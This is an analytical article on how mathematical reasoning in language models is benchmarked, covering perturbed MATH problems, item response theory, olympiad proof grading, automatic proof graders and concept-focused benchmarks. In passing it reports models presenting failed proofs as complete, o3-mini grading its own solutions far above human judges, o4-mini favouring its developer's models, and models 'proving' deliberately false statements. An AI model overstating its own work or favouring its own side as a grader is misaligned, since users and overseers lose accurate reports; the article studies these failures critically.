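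GPT-4o did the division correctly but then continued as if a factor had cancelled. It stated that y is unbounded in both directions and that x cannot be 0, then answered that y can be anything except 0. But y is 0 when x = −1, and it is never 1. Confusing the excluded x with the excluded y is an easy mistake, and Huang and colleagues make it in a figure, where they exclude −1 and −2 from the two easier ranges.

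Other hard versions have a polynomial of higher degree, a number too large to allow trying every case, or a changed condition that removes the problem's symmetry. The researchers did not let models run code, because a short search program could solve many of the problems.

### Scores on the three versions

The table gives percentage scores for 8 of the 18 models, all from 2024 or earlier.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
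|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3 | 95.0 | 78.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5 | 91.0 | 78.1 |
| o1-preview | 87.8 | 87.8 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77.8 | 77.4 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 62.0 | 39.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5 | 58.4 | 38.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6 | 31.5 | 10.0 |
| MetaMath 13B | 21.2 | 7.5 | 5.7 |

The drops on the hard versions are much too large to be due to chance. For o1-mini, the gap between the simple and hard versions is 16.5 points, or about six standard errors. The smaller drops on the simple versions are less certain. GPT-4o's 5-point drop is a little over one standard error if we treat the two sets of problems as independent samples.

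MetaMath, a small model with specialised mathematical training, shows the effect of memorising problems. Of the 279 original problems, 164 come from MATH's training set, which developers are free to use. MetaMath solved 32.3% of those but only 7.3% of their simple versions, in which the numbers were changed. On the test set, it solved 5.2% of the originals and 7.8% of their simple versions.

Memorising the original problems cannot explain why the strongest models' scores drop on the hard versions. On problems based on the test set, o1-mini's score fell from 97.4% on the simple versions to 77.4% on the hard ones. On problems based on the training set, it fell from 93.3% to 79.3%.

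### Old methods on new problems

Huang and colleagues then looked at problems where a model failed the hard version but had solved the original or the simple version. There were 56 such problems for o1-mini. They inspected 20 errors each from o1-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. By memorisation they mean that the model used the original method without checking that it still applied, or assumed that the original conditions still held. The other errors were ordinary, such as algebra slips and missed cases.

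In one example, ten people sit at a round table and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The original problem is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and 10 of them put the three in consecutive seats, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12. In the hard version, the three present in a set order, and the problem is to find the probability that the first presenter sits next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must sit between the other two. There are 10 × 2 = 20 such arrangements out of 10 × 9 × 8 = 720, so the answer is 1/36.

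Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly reasoned that all three must sit together, but it ignored the condition about the middle seat and answered 1/12. It could solve the problem, but not reliably. When the researchers ran the problem 20 times, Claude solved it in half of the runs, and only 30% of its mistakes were of this kind.

Another example is weaker evidence of misunderstanding. The original problem asks for all whole numbers n that satisfy an equation, and its hard version changes the equation and asks for only the smallest n. In a quarter of its runs, o1-mini solved the new equation correctly but answered "10 and 13" instead of 10.

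Twenty errors per model is a small sample. Memorisation explained 8 of the 20 for o1-mini, so the true share could plausibly be between about 20% and 60%. If that range holds for the 56 problems, memorisation errors would account for roughly a quarter to three quarters of o1-mini's 16.5-point drop. The difference between the two models could easily be due to chance.

### Showing the original solution

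Huang and colleagues put the original problem and its solution in the prompt, which should lower scores on the hard versions if models rely too heavily on a familiar method. On those versions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead rose from 38.7% to 49.5% and GPT-4o from 39.4% to 43.0%, while o1-mini stayed at 78.5%. On the simple versions the addition helped a great deal, as expected, and Claude rose from 58.4% to 83.2%.

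When shown the original solution as an example, o1-mini solved 24 hard problems that it had failed before and failed 24 that it had solved. Huang and colleagues argue that the example has two effects that partly cancel out, and they attribute the losses to it misleading the model. Some of these changes would have happened anyway, because a model that solves a problem in half of its runs will often switch between right and wrong when it tries again.

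The original solution may well mislead a model on particular problems, but on balance it helped. When the researchers instead showed models a random solved problem from the same subject, 14 of the 15 models tested this way did worse on the hard versions than they had with the original solution. GPT-4o, for example, scored 37.3% with the random problem and 43.0% with the original. The original solution probably helped because the hard versions still share some mathematics with the originals.

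### Difficulty, discrimination and ability

To interpret scores like these, it helps to separate how hard a question is from how able the solver is. Psychologists developed item response theory to do this for human exams. It starts from a table showing who answered which question correctly, and estimates an ability for each test-taker and one or more properties of each question. In the two-parameter version, the chance of a correct answer is

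P = 1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))),

where θ is the ability of the model taking the test and b is the difficulty of the question. When θ equals b, the chance is 50%. The number a is the question's discrimination, which is how steeply the chance rises with ability. If a is 2, a model one unit above the question's difficulty has an 88% chance and a model one unit below has a 12% chance. If a is 0.2, the chances are 55% and 45%, so the question hardly distinguishes between the two models.

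If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, the answer key may be wrong. Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab used response patterns to flag suspicious questions in nine benchmarks, and experts confirmed flaws in up to 84% of those. The researchers cite an error rate of up to 5% for GSM8K, well above the 1.7% its creators found in their own sample.

A question gives the most information about a model's ability when its difficulty is close to that ability. The standard measure of this information is a²P(1 − P), where P is the model's chance of solving the question and a is how sharply that chance rises with ability. For the same a, a question that a model has a 98% chance of solving gives about a thirteenth as much information as one it has a 50% chance of solving.

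In *Rethinking Math Benchmarks*, Castleman, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) used item response theory to study whether teachers could rely on benchmark rankings to choose a model for tutoring. They analyzed GSM8K, MATH and MathOdyssey, which combines university calculus with olympiad-style problems. They found GSM8K too easy to measure the leading models well and MathOdyssey too hard. They considered MATH the best suited of the three to the models of the time, but scores have since risen so far that it now has much the same problem as GSM8K.

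Castleman and colleagues also found that the ranking of models by overall accuracy changed from one subset of questions to another, and that it changed when they used only questions with high discrimination. For example, suppose a test has 10 questions that separate models well and 90 that hardly separate them. Model A solves 9 of the 10 and 85 of the 90, while model B solves 7 and 88. B has the higher total, 95 to 94, although A did better on the questions that track ability. They recommend using this kind of analysis to choose questions for future benchmarks.

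Better questions would make rankings more stable but would not show what the ability θ is. If every question rewards the accurate use of known methods, θ measures procedural competence, however well the questions discriminate. The research institute Ai2 has extended the approach to estimate several abilities at once, which may help to separate them, but someone still has to decide what each ability is. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a textbook on measurement, stresses that no purely statistical procedure can establish that a benchmark measures what it is claimed to measure.

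### Harder, or not understood?

A model that doesn't understand its methods should do worse on the hard versions in MATH-Perturb, but so should one that does, because Huang and colleagues designed the new problems to require deeper mathematics. For example, a pupil may know when a factor cancels and still not know how to find the smallest value of x + 2/x.

The simple versions are a good control for unfamiliar wording and numbers, since they are just as new to the model and scores on them barely fell. Looking only at problems where the model solved an easier version is also sensible. But neither step holds difficulty constant. People solved both GSM8K and GSM1k problems as a check that the two sets were equally hard, and MATH-Perturb has no such human scores. Another good control would be a set of problems that are as hard as the hard versions but do not resemble any well-known problem. If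 models did worse on the hard versions than on those problems, the familiar appearance would be the cause.

Item response theory roughly predicts the effect of difficulty alone. If every question has the same discrimination, making a test harder by a fixed amount lowers the log-odds of a correct answer, log(P/(1 − P)), equally for every model. From the simple to the hard versions, the log-odds fell by 0.92 for GPT-4o, 0.97 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 1.01 for o1-preview. For 15 of the 18 models, they fell by between about 0.7 and 1.2. This comparison is approximate because it uses average scores rather than individual questions, but the drops look much like what we would expect if the hard versions were simply harder by about the same amount for every model.

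o1-mini had the largest fall, 1.65. This fits the finding that it often reused old methods, but the figure is imprecise because o1-mini made only 14 errors on the simple versions. A uniform fall also does not rule out misapplied methods, because in item response theory anything that makes models fail counts as difficulty, including a tempting wrong method.

*RIDE* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the same problem. Li and colleagues had 35 language models answer 2,000 questions and used the results to estimate each question's difficulty. They then trained another model to rewrite competition problems, rewarding it for versions that were harder but still correct. Scores on the rewritten problems fell by an average of 21.7%, and even GPT-5 did worse. Li and colleagues take this as a sign of limited robustness in mathematical reasoning. But they had selected for problems that models find difficult,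 so lower scores were to be expected whether or not the models understood the mathematics.

An answer of 1/12 to the seating problem is more informative than any of these drops, because it is the answer to the original problem and comes from ignoring a condition in the new one. Errors like this show that some strong models of 2024 did not always check whether a familiar method still applied. There is much less evidence about newer models. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Mathematical Problem Solving on MATH-Perturb MP-hard* lists February 2026 results with a top score of 56.3%, but the models include Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, which are far from the strongest of 2026.

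o1-mini solved 78.5% of the hard versions, so it cannot have been relying only on the methods that solve the originals. But the hard versions can often be solved by another standard method. For example, finding the smallest value of x + 2/x takes the same inequality as the MATH problem with ab = 8. The hard versions therefore test whether a solver can tell which known method applies, which is part of theoretical understanding but doesn't require a new idea.

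## Olympiad proofs graded in full

MATH-Perturb catches a misapplied method only when the mistake changes the final answer. In a proof-based olympiad, contestants write out the whole argument and graders check it for gaps. In March 2025, researchers graded language models this way on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Most scored below 5%, although leading models already rivalled the best human contestants in contests that check only final answers. Sixteen months later, two AI systems got perfect scores on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) problems, so the USAMO results, though accurate for the models tested, were a poor guide to what language models would soon be able to do.

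### Seven points a problem

The USAMO and the IMO each have six problems. Graders give each solution 0 to 7 points, for a maximum total of 42, and award partial credit for significant progress towards a proof, not for effort or length.

One problem from the 2025 USAMO asks contestants to prove that, for any positive whole numbers k and d, the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are all greater than d for every large enough odd number n. For k = 2 and n = 101, the base is 202, and 101² = 50 × 202 + 101, so the digits are 50 and 101.

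To prove this in general, number the digits from the right, starting at i = 0. There are at most k digits, because nᵏ is less than (2n)ᵏ, so i is at most k − 1. To get digit i, take the remainder when nᵏ is divided by (2n)ⁱ⁺¹, divide it by (2n)ⁱ and round down. Since nⁱ⁺¹ divides both nᵏ and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹, it also divides the remainder. The remainder can't be zero, because nᵏ is odd and (2n)ⁱ⁺¹ is even. It is therefore at least nⁱ⁺¹, which makes the digit at least n/2ⁱ, rounded down. So every digit is greater than d once n reaches 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1).

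Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *Proof or Bluff?*, gave 1 point for a formula for the digits, 3 for rewriting it in a form that is easy to bound, 2 for the bound and 1 for finishing. They withheld the last point from anyone who did not prove that there are at most k digits. A solver who only worked out examples like 101² would get nothing. Final-answer scoring could not use this problem, because it has no final answer to check.

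Other olympiad problems do have a short answer, and a solver can get it right without a valid proof. Another 2025 USAMO problem takes row n of Pascal's triangle, raises each entry to the power k, adds the results and divides by n + 1. For which k is the result a whole number for every n? Here is a flawed solution:

> Row 2 is 1, 2, 1, so it gives (2 + 2ᵏ)/3. This is not a whole number when k is odd, so odd k fail. For k = 2, the first three rows give 1, 2 and 5. For k = 4, they give 1, 6 and 41. These are all whole numbers, so every even k works.

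The answer and the argument for odd k are correct. But the argument for even k, the hard half of the problem, checks only six of infinitely many cases. Final-answer scoring would give full marks, while an olympiad grader would give partial credit at most.

### The 2025 USAMO

Petrov and colleagues had eleven reasoning models attempt each of the six problems four times. They tested the first models within hours of the problems' release, so those models could not have seen the solutions in training. Two of four judges independently graded each problem. All four had been on a national IMO team or had reached the last stage of selection for one. The USAMO doesn't publish its marking schemes, so the judges wrote their own from solutions they had checked.

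The May 2025 version of DeepSeek-R1 scored highest, with 12.6 points out of 42, or 30%. Seven of the models scored below 5%, and only one of their 168 solutions, by xAI's Grok 3, earned all seven points. The four better models got most of their points on the two easiest problems.

The same models did far better when only the answer counted. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) cites a score of 99.5% for o4-mini on the 2025 AIME, the qualifying contest for the USAMO. On the USAMO, o4-mini got 19%. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison because it tested models on olympiad problems of both kinds. IMO-AnswerBench has 400 problems with short answers, and IMO-ProofBench has 60 that require a proof. The table gives percentage scores on both for the four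 models that did best in *Proof or Bluff?*, using only the harder half of IMO-ProofBench.

| Model | USAMO 2025 proofs | IMO-AnswerBench | IMO-ProofBench, advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 30.0 | 60.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.5 | 68.2 | 17.6 |
| o3 | 21.7 | 61.1 | 20.5 |
| o4-mini | 19.0 | 67.9 | 11.4 |

The two sets contain different problems, so part of the gap may come from the proof problems being harder. The scores are also imprecise. IMO-ProofBench includes the six USAMO problems, and on those Luong and colleagues gave o3 52.4% and DeepSeek-R1 0%. They graded one solution per problem, so a single full solution was worth 17 percentage points. The small sample doesn't easily explain DeepSeek-R1's zero, because the model had solved the first problem perfectly in all four of its attempts for Petrov and colleagues. Differences in settings or in how strictly the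 solutions were graded probably contributed. Small proof contests can show whether a model is good or bad at proofs, but not which of two similar models is better.

### How the proofs failed

The judges recorded the first serious mistake in each solution and sorted the mistakes into four classes. The most common was flawed logic. In one example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed that one number in a sequence would have to be zero, then claimed without proving it that the same logic applied to all the others. Because the first number was 1, the model declared a contradiction. Models also skipped essential steps by calling them trivial.

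The second class was unproven assumptions, as when o3-mini placed a point outside a circle without checking. The third was miscalculation, which was fairly rare except in the original DeepSeek-R1. The fourth, which Petrov and colleagues called "creativity", was using the wrong overall strategy. In one problem, the task was to determine which player can always win a game, and most models argued for the wrong player. Models also tended to repeat the same failed strategy in all four attempts.

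Human contestants usually know when they have not solved a problem, but the models almost always presented the problem as solved. The exceptions were two attempts in which o3 wrote that it could not produce a rigorous proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro often cited theorems that the judges could not find.

Some mistakes seemed to come from final-answer training, in which developers reward a model for putting the right answer in a box. On the Pascal's triangle problem, QwQ found that all even k satisfy the condition, then boxed only the number 2. Models also often assumed that a pattern in small cases would continue, which can be enough when only the answer is graded.

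Full grading still does not measure every part of higher-order reasoning. The models solved the geometry problem in 9 of 44 attempts, always by long algebraic calculation rather than by noticing a property of the figure. A correct calculation is a valid proof and deserves all seven points, so the grade measures rigour but not whether the solver had an elegant idea.

### From 5% to a perfect score

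In July 2025, four months after the USAMO test, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 out of 42 on that year's IMO problems, which is gold-medal level. USAMO scores also rose quickly. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the testing platform MathArena, reports that the best model released before the 2025 USAMO scored just below 5% on it. On the 2026 contest, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 95.2%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 47.0%.

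In July 2026 the Chinese companies Huawei and Xiaohongshu announced perfect scores of 42 on that year's IMO problems. Only 7 of the 666 human contestants scored 42, according to InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026). The companies received the problems after the contestants had sat the exam and had to submit solutions by a deadline. Xiaohongshu said the rules forbade human help and the organisers marked the work. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed Huawei's score in a statement carried by 中华网's *Agent全球首次满分攻克IMO赛题，华为小艺数学推理能力新跃迁* (2026).

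Huawei built an agent specially for the contest, with tools for algebra and for drawing figures, according to *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛* (钟, 2026). Xiaohongshu, also known as RedNote, entered a language model called dots-note-3.0. *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* (Chen, 2026) describes it as the lightest of a family of three and also gives the 2025 scores. Deedy Das, a partner at the investment firm Menlo Ventures, reported that four other AI systems scored 42 when given the problems unofficially.

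Petrov and colleagues concluded that the models of early 2025 were "far from capable of rigorous olympiad-level reasoning". The evidence was good for the responses they graded. They also suggested that the training methods of the time might be insufficient for tasks that require such precision, and called for substantial advances. Those advances came within months, so the weakness did not reflect a permanent limit of language models. Neither memorised solutions nor lucky answers can explain the change, because the 2026 contests used new problems and graders read the proofs.

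How people used the models also affected their scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 55.2% on the easier half of IMO-ProofBench when it answered directly, and 69.5% inside a harness, software that called it repeatedly to check and revise its proofs. On the harder half, the harness raised its score from 17.6% to 24.8%. The version of Gemini Deep Think that won gold in 2025 scored 65.7% on that half. A single response can therefore understate what a model can do, but most of the improvement seems to have come from better models.

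### Marking proofs automatically

Expert graders are expensive, so researchers have tried to replace them with language models. IMO-ProofBench's marking guidelines simplify the seven-point scale. A complete proof gets 7, one with minor errors gets 6, a mostly wrong attempt with some relevant results gets 1, and anything else gets 0. Human graders may still give scores in between.

Its harder half contains 18 newly written problems, 6 altered from the 2024 IMO and the 6 from the 2025 USAMO. The new problems help detect contamination. A version of Grok 4 that uses extra computing power scored 76.2% on the USAMO problems but 11.1% on the new ones. Three of its attempts at new problems failed for technical reasons and counted as zero, but even three perfect solutions would have raised its score on the new problems only to about 28%. Gemini Deep Think scored 69.0% on the USAMO problems and 61.1%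 on the new ones. Google researchers wrote this benchmark and used it to develop Deep Think, so its lead over rival models deserves some caution.

The automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, is Gemini 2.5 Pro prompted with the problem, a correct solution, the marking guidelines and the proof to be marked. Across 14 public models, its average scores correlated with human scores at 0.96 on the easier half and 0.93 on the harder half. Across 170 internal Google systems, the correlation on the harder half was 0.87.

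These correlations are weak evidence that a grader scores individual proofs accurately. If a grader is typically wrong by 2 points on each proof, and its errors are independent, the error in an average over 30 proofs is only about 2/√30 ≈ 0.4 points. Luong and colleagues tested the harder task of grading individual proofs, using 1,000 proofs sorted into four grades of roughly equal size. The models saw no correct solution or grading guidelines, and the best of them, o3, chose the right grade 54% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. ProofAutoGrader also sometimes missed major logical errors or marked down correct proofs that took an unusual route, which is a serious flaw in a test of creative insight.

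Averaging scores does not remove a grader's bias. In *Proof or Bluff?*, human judges gave o3-mini's solutions 0.9 points out of 42, while o3-mini gave its own solutions 19.5. o4-mini's grades were closer to the human ones, but it overscored the four models from OpenAI, its own developer, by about 8.5 points on average, compared with 2.8 for the others.

Human graders disagree too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct solutions to the 2025 USAMO and had two experts grade 48 of the altered solutions. The experts gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point 85% of the time. Their quadratic weighted kappa was 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and large disagreements are penalised most. None of the 20 models agreed with the human grades that well. The researchers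 got better results by having a model argue for each grade from 0 to 7 and then repeatedly judge those arguments, with more effort spent on the promising grades.

For the 2026 USAMO, the MathArena team used a jury of three models and then reviewed every solution by hand. The jury scored Claude Opus 4.6 at 46.4%, and the review changed this only to 47.0%. One juror, Gemini 3.1 Pro, would have given it 66.1%. The close agreement between the jury and the review is encouraging, but the reviewers started from the jury's grades, so the two sets of scores are not independent.

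Automatic marking is also getting cheaper. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) reports that the best cheap open-weight models agree with human pass/fail decisions as well as leading models do, at 1–10% of the cost. Requiring every judge in a panel to approve a proof lets fewer bad proofs pass than a majority vote does, but rejects more good ones.

### Making olympiad problems easier to mark

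Chen and colleagues built the RIMO benchmark to avoid unreliable judges. In one of their examples, GPT-4o worked out that an answer was equal to the correct formula but marked it wrong because it was written as two separate cases. The 335 RIMO problems with whole-number answers need no such judge, but rewriting a problem to have one of these answers can remove the part that requires a proof. For example, a problem that asks for a proof that several circles meet at a point can become a question about how many points they have in common, and a solver can guess the answer, 1, from a sketch.

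RIMO also has 456 proof problems, which it divides into one to four steps for an automatic grader to mark. One is to prove that a₂₀₂₃ is at least 3,034, where a₁, a₂, ..., a₂₀₂₃ are whole numbers defined from a list of distinct positive numbers. The first step is to show that if one increase in the sequence is exactly 1, the next must be at least 2. The rest is then easy, because the sequence starts at 1 and its 2,022 increases form 1,011 pairs. Each pair adds at least 3, so the last number is at least 1 + 3,033 = 3,034.

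Dividing the problem this way shows more precisely where a model fails. But a large part of solving the original problem is coming up with the idea to compare consecutive increases, which the first step gives away. These problems therefore test whether a model can prove the steps more than whether it can find them.

### Proofs in a very simple language

ProofGrid, a May 2026 benchmark by Arkoudas and Batzoglou, uses a program instead of human or AI judges to check every step of a proof. Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, allows this for advanced mathematics, but ProofGrid uses simple logic that a short prompt can explain. For instance, to prove "not p" from "if p then q" and "not q", a solver assumes p, derives q, notes the contradiction and concludes "not p". In other tasks, the model checks a proof or fills in missing parts. The checker tolerates small slips in notation and reports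 the first real error.

The ProofGrid paper argues that a hard final-answer problem may not test reasoning, because a model may know a fact that makes it easy. Suppose a model must decide whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that no two linked points match. If it knows the relevant theorem, it only has to look for a loop with an odd number of links. ProofGrid's problems use abstract symbols, so remembered facts help little.

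The main example is o4-mini, which usually finished in the bottom half of the 24 models on ProofGrid despite its near-perfect AIME score. On one proof-writing task it scored 6%, compared with 22% for o3. GPT-4.1 scored 87.6% on a sample of MATH problems, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91%, but on another proof-writing task it scored 35%, compared with 94% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These results show that final-answer scores can hide large differences between models. But o4-mini may have reasoned its way through the AIME and just been bad at an unfamiliar proof language. ProofGrid also covers a narrow kind of reasoning, with no geometry or number theory. Arkoudas and Batzoglou found that leading models often planned a proof well but made mistakes when writing it out. More surprisingly, models often used steps in their own proofs that they correctly rejected when shown them separately.

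### Problems known to have short solutions

Even in a fairly graded olympiad, contestants have information that someone working on an open problem lacks. Organisers choose problems that school pupils can solve in a few hours with elementary mathematics, so contestants know that a short proof exists. They also know from the words "prove that" that the statement is true. A model might do well under these conditions by trying familiar tricks until one works.

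Knowing that a proof exists does not make it easy to find. All 666 contestants at the 2026 IMO knew that each problem had a solution, and only 7 got full marks. The models of March 2025 had the same advantage and mostly scored below 5%, so it cannot explain the rise in scores since then. Olympiad scores are good evidence that models can now find and write rigorous proofs for new problems, even if those problems resemble older ones.

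The objection is more convincing as a warning about what else a model can do. In another MathArena test, researchers altered results from recent papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. A model passed if it identified the error or said that it had no proof. GPT-5.4, which scored 95.2% on the 2026 USAMO, passed only 37.7% of the time, and GPT-5.5 passed 71.7%. The statements were at research level and the prompt asked for a proof, so some failures may reflect a readiness to follow instructions rather than bad mathematics. But a mathematician who asked these models to prove a statement not known to be true would face the same problem, and would have to check the proof or find someone who could.

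## Tests of theoretical understanding

Someone who understands a theorem can say what goes wrong when one of its conditions is missing. Olympiad problems rarely test this directly, because a contestant can apply a theorem correctly without knowing why it needs each condition. Three benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 aim to test understanding of concepts. In CounterMATH, models judge whether university-level statements are true, and researchers check the examples the models give as evidence. GAUSS sorts problems by the skill they require and produces a profile of a model's skills rather than a single score. ContextMATH puts known competition problems into realistic stories. All three exposed weaknesses in models up to GPT-5, but their scores also depend on factors such as recall of textbooks and tolerance for awkward wording.

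### What a counterexample shows

A theorem of calculus states that a continuous function on a closed, bounded interval has a largest value. "Closed" means that the interval includes its endpoints, and the claim is false without that condition. For example, the function f(x) = x has no largest value on the numbers strictly between 0 and 1, because it gets arbitrarily close to 1 but never reaches it.

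A person can quote a theorem without being able to produce a counterexample that shows why one of its conditions is needed. According to *Learning to Disprove* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a counterexample to a theorem with one condition dropped must meet the remaining conditions and break the conclusion. It must also break the dropped condition, because otherwise the theorem would apply to it. Finding one therefore requires some idea of what each condition is for.

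*One Example Shown, Many Concepts Known!* (Li, Kuang et al., 2025) introduces CounterMATH, a set of 1,216 statements from Chinese textbooks of counterexamples in algebra, topology, real analysis and functional analysis. Each statement comes with a verdict of true or false and the book's supporting example. The paper illustrates the idea with the false statement that all continuous functions are differentiable, meaning that their graphs have a definite slope at every point. The counterexample is f(x) = |x|. Its graph has no break at 0, but the slope between 0 and a nearby point h is |h|/h, which is 1 when h is positive and −1 when h is negative, so the graph has no single slope at 0.

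### Verdicts and examples

The table gives results for 6 of the models. The verdict score is an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged over true and false statements. GPT-4o judged whether each example matched the textbook's, and the last column uses the stricter of two measures of that match.

| Model | Verdict score | Gave an example (%) | Example matched the book (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
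| o1-preview | 60.1 | 55.8 | 39.8 |
| GPT-4o | 59.0 | 44.7 | 19.7 |
| Qwen-max | 58.9 | 61.8 | 30.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 72B | 41.8 | 76.6 | 38.9 |
| MetaMath 7B | 31.0 | 26.5 | 0.4 |
| WizardMath 7B | 27.9 | 43.2 | 6.4 |

Most of the statements are true, so a model that always answered "true" would score between 33 and 50. The two small models at the bottom scored lower, perhaps because they did not answer in the required format.

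The verdict and example scores measure different things, so subtracting the example score from the verdict score does not give the share of correct verdicts that lack a valid example. Comparing models on both scores is more informative. GPT-4o and o1-preview had almost equal verdict scores, but o1-preview matched the book's example twice as often. Qwen2.5-Math 72B matched it nearly as often as o1-preview, despite a much lower verdict score. These differences would not be visible if answers were marked only as true or false.

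The example scores probably understate what the models could do. The standard prompt contained instructions to reason step by step and answer true or false, but no request for an example. When Li and colleagues added one, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave examples for 79.0% of statements, up from 74.2%.

A valid example can also fail because it differs from the book's. The cube root of x is another continuous function with no definite slope at 0, since its graph becomes vertical there. If the book uses |x|, a grader looking for an equivalent example should reject the cube root. GPT-4o agreed with human judgements 93.5% of the time in a check of 100 cases, but the humans were also judging whether examples matched the book's, so their agreement does not establish whether the rejected examples were wrong.

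*Learning to Disprove* removes this problem by translating the statements into 1,058 problems in Lean, so that a computer accepts any counterexample with a valid proof. DeepSeek-R1 solved 61 of them in one attempt and 158 within nine. A model trained for the task solved 222 in one attempt and 302 within nine. But a model may find a correct counterexample and still fail because it can't write the proof in Lean. Another model translated the statements and made some mistakes, so some of the problems may have no solution.

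### GAUSS and its twelve skills

A single score for CounterMATH combines knowledge of definitions, a search for examples and the ability to check them. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *GAUSS*, try to separate such abilities. They divide mathematics into twelve skills in three domains:

- Knowledge and understanding covers memory, mastery of theories, and calculation.
- Problem solving and communication covers strategy, logical reasoning, and writing.
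- Learning, meta-skills and creativity covers learning new knowledge, intuition, abstract thinking, modelling, generalisation, and creativity.

One of the two problems on mastery of theories involves the s-cobordism theorem, a result about high-dimensional shapes. A cobordism is a shape that connects two others, as a tube connects the circles at its ends. The theorem gives conditions under which the connecting shape is equivalent to a straight tube, which makes its two ends equivalent too. The task is to prove that a certain seven-dimensional shape M, the boundary of an eight-dimensional shape, is equivalent to a standard one. The reference solution removes a tunnel whose wall is the standard shape from the eight-dimensional shape. What remains connects the standard shape to M, and applying the theorem to it completes the proof.

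The rubric gives one point for a correct proof and nothing otherwise. GPT-5 got zero. It treated a map from M to the standard shape (a rule that sends each point of M to a point of the standard shape) as a shape connecting the two. The benchmark is meant to find this kind of conceptual error.

The profile built from such problems is much weaker evidence. GPT-5 is the only model with a full profile, and Zhang and colleagues compare it with only partial results for o4-mini. About 40 problems cover 26 subskills, and 16 of the subskills have a single problem, so their scores can only be 0% or 100%. GPT-5 scored 0% on mastery of theories because it failed both problems, but a model that solves three-quarters of such problems would still fail two in a row about one time in sixteen.

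The profile also leaves out partial credit. On two problems about stating definitions and results in probability theory, GPT-5 earned 1 point out of 2 and 2 out of 3. Both counted as failures, so the profile lists 0%, with the comment that the model struggles to state theorems precisely. The skills are also not tested at equal difficulty. GPT-5 got 0% for calculation as well, on two hard problems, although it had done well on the calculation stage of Hou and colleagues' benchmark.

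Learning new knowledge is the most interesting skill on the list because a model cannot show it by recall, but the problems do not really test it. In one, the model is told that it has come across "local chordal multiple SLE systems" while reading a particular paper, and it must explain the concept and restate its assumptions. The problem names the paper but quotes none of it, so the model has nothing new to learn from. GPT-5 passed both problems of this type, which suggests that it already knew the material, worked it out from related knowledge or looked it up.

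Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, use far more problems, with 1,099 for understanding concepts and 1,135 for applying theorems. They leave out the learning of new knowledge because they consider it hard to evaluate in a single test. Their concept task is shallower than the GAUSS problems, since a model only has to list the concepts a problem requires.

They included newer models in their planning tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 84.0 for writing a complete plan but 49.4 for choosing the next step of a partly finished solution, and GPT-5.2 scored 85.1 and 41.0. Graders compared each next step with one reference solution, so a different but equally good step could lose marks, much as a different counterexample can in CounterMATH.

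### Known problems in unfamiliar stories

Knowing when a theorem applies includes recognising that it applies to a situation not described in mathematical terms. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Abstract to Contextual*, built ContextMATH to test this. They started with AIME problems from 2024 and 2025 and the harder problems in a 500-problem sample of MATH. OpenAI's o1-mini rewrote the problems as stories, and three people with backgrounds in competitive mathematics reviewed the stories. A second version of each AIME problem also hides some of the conditions in small puzzles.

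One original problem asks how many ordered triples of positive whole numbers a, b and c, none larger than 3⁶, make a³ + b³ + c³ a multiple of 3⁷. The answer is the remainder when that number is divided by 1,000. In the first story, the three numbers are outputs of parts of an energy system, and 3⁶ and 3⁷ are written as 729 and 2,187. In the second, three drones each take a whole number of steps below an unstated power of 3. Since 250 steps are allowed and 2,000 are not, the limit must be 729, the only power of 3 between them. The sum of the cubes must be a multiple of another unstated power of 3, which must be 3⁷ because 1,458 (2 × 3⁶) fails and 8,748 (4 × 3⁷) works.

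The table gives percentage scores on the 30 AIME problems from 2025.

| Model | Original | Story | Story with hidden conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90.0 | 80.0 | 66.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.7 | 73.3 | 53.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.3 | 56.7 | 50.0 |
| o3 | 76.7 | 70.0 | 60.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 70.0 | 54.4 | 45.0 |

Across all 61 models, the plain stories lowered scores by an average of 13 points. Hidden conditions lowered them by 34 points for open models and 20 for proprietary ones. The proprietary models had only one attempt per problem, so their individual results are imprecise. Over both years, GPT-5 solved 54 of the 60 original problems, 49 as plain stories and 44 with hidden conditions. The drop from 54 to 49 could easily be chance, but the drop from 54 to 44 probably is not.

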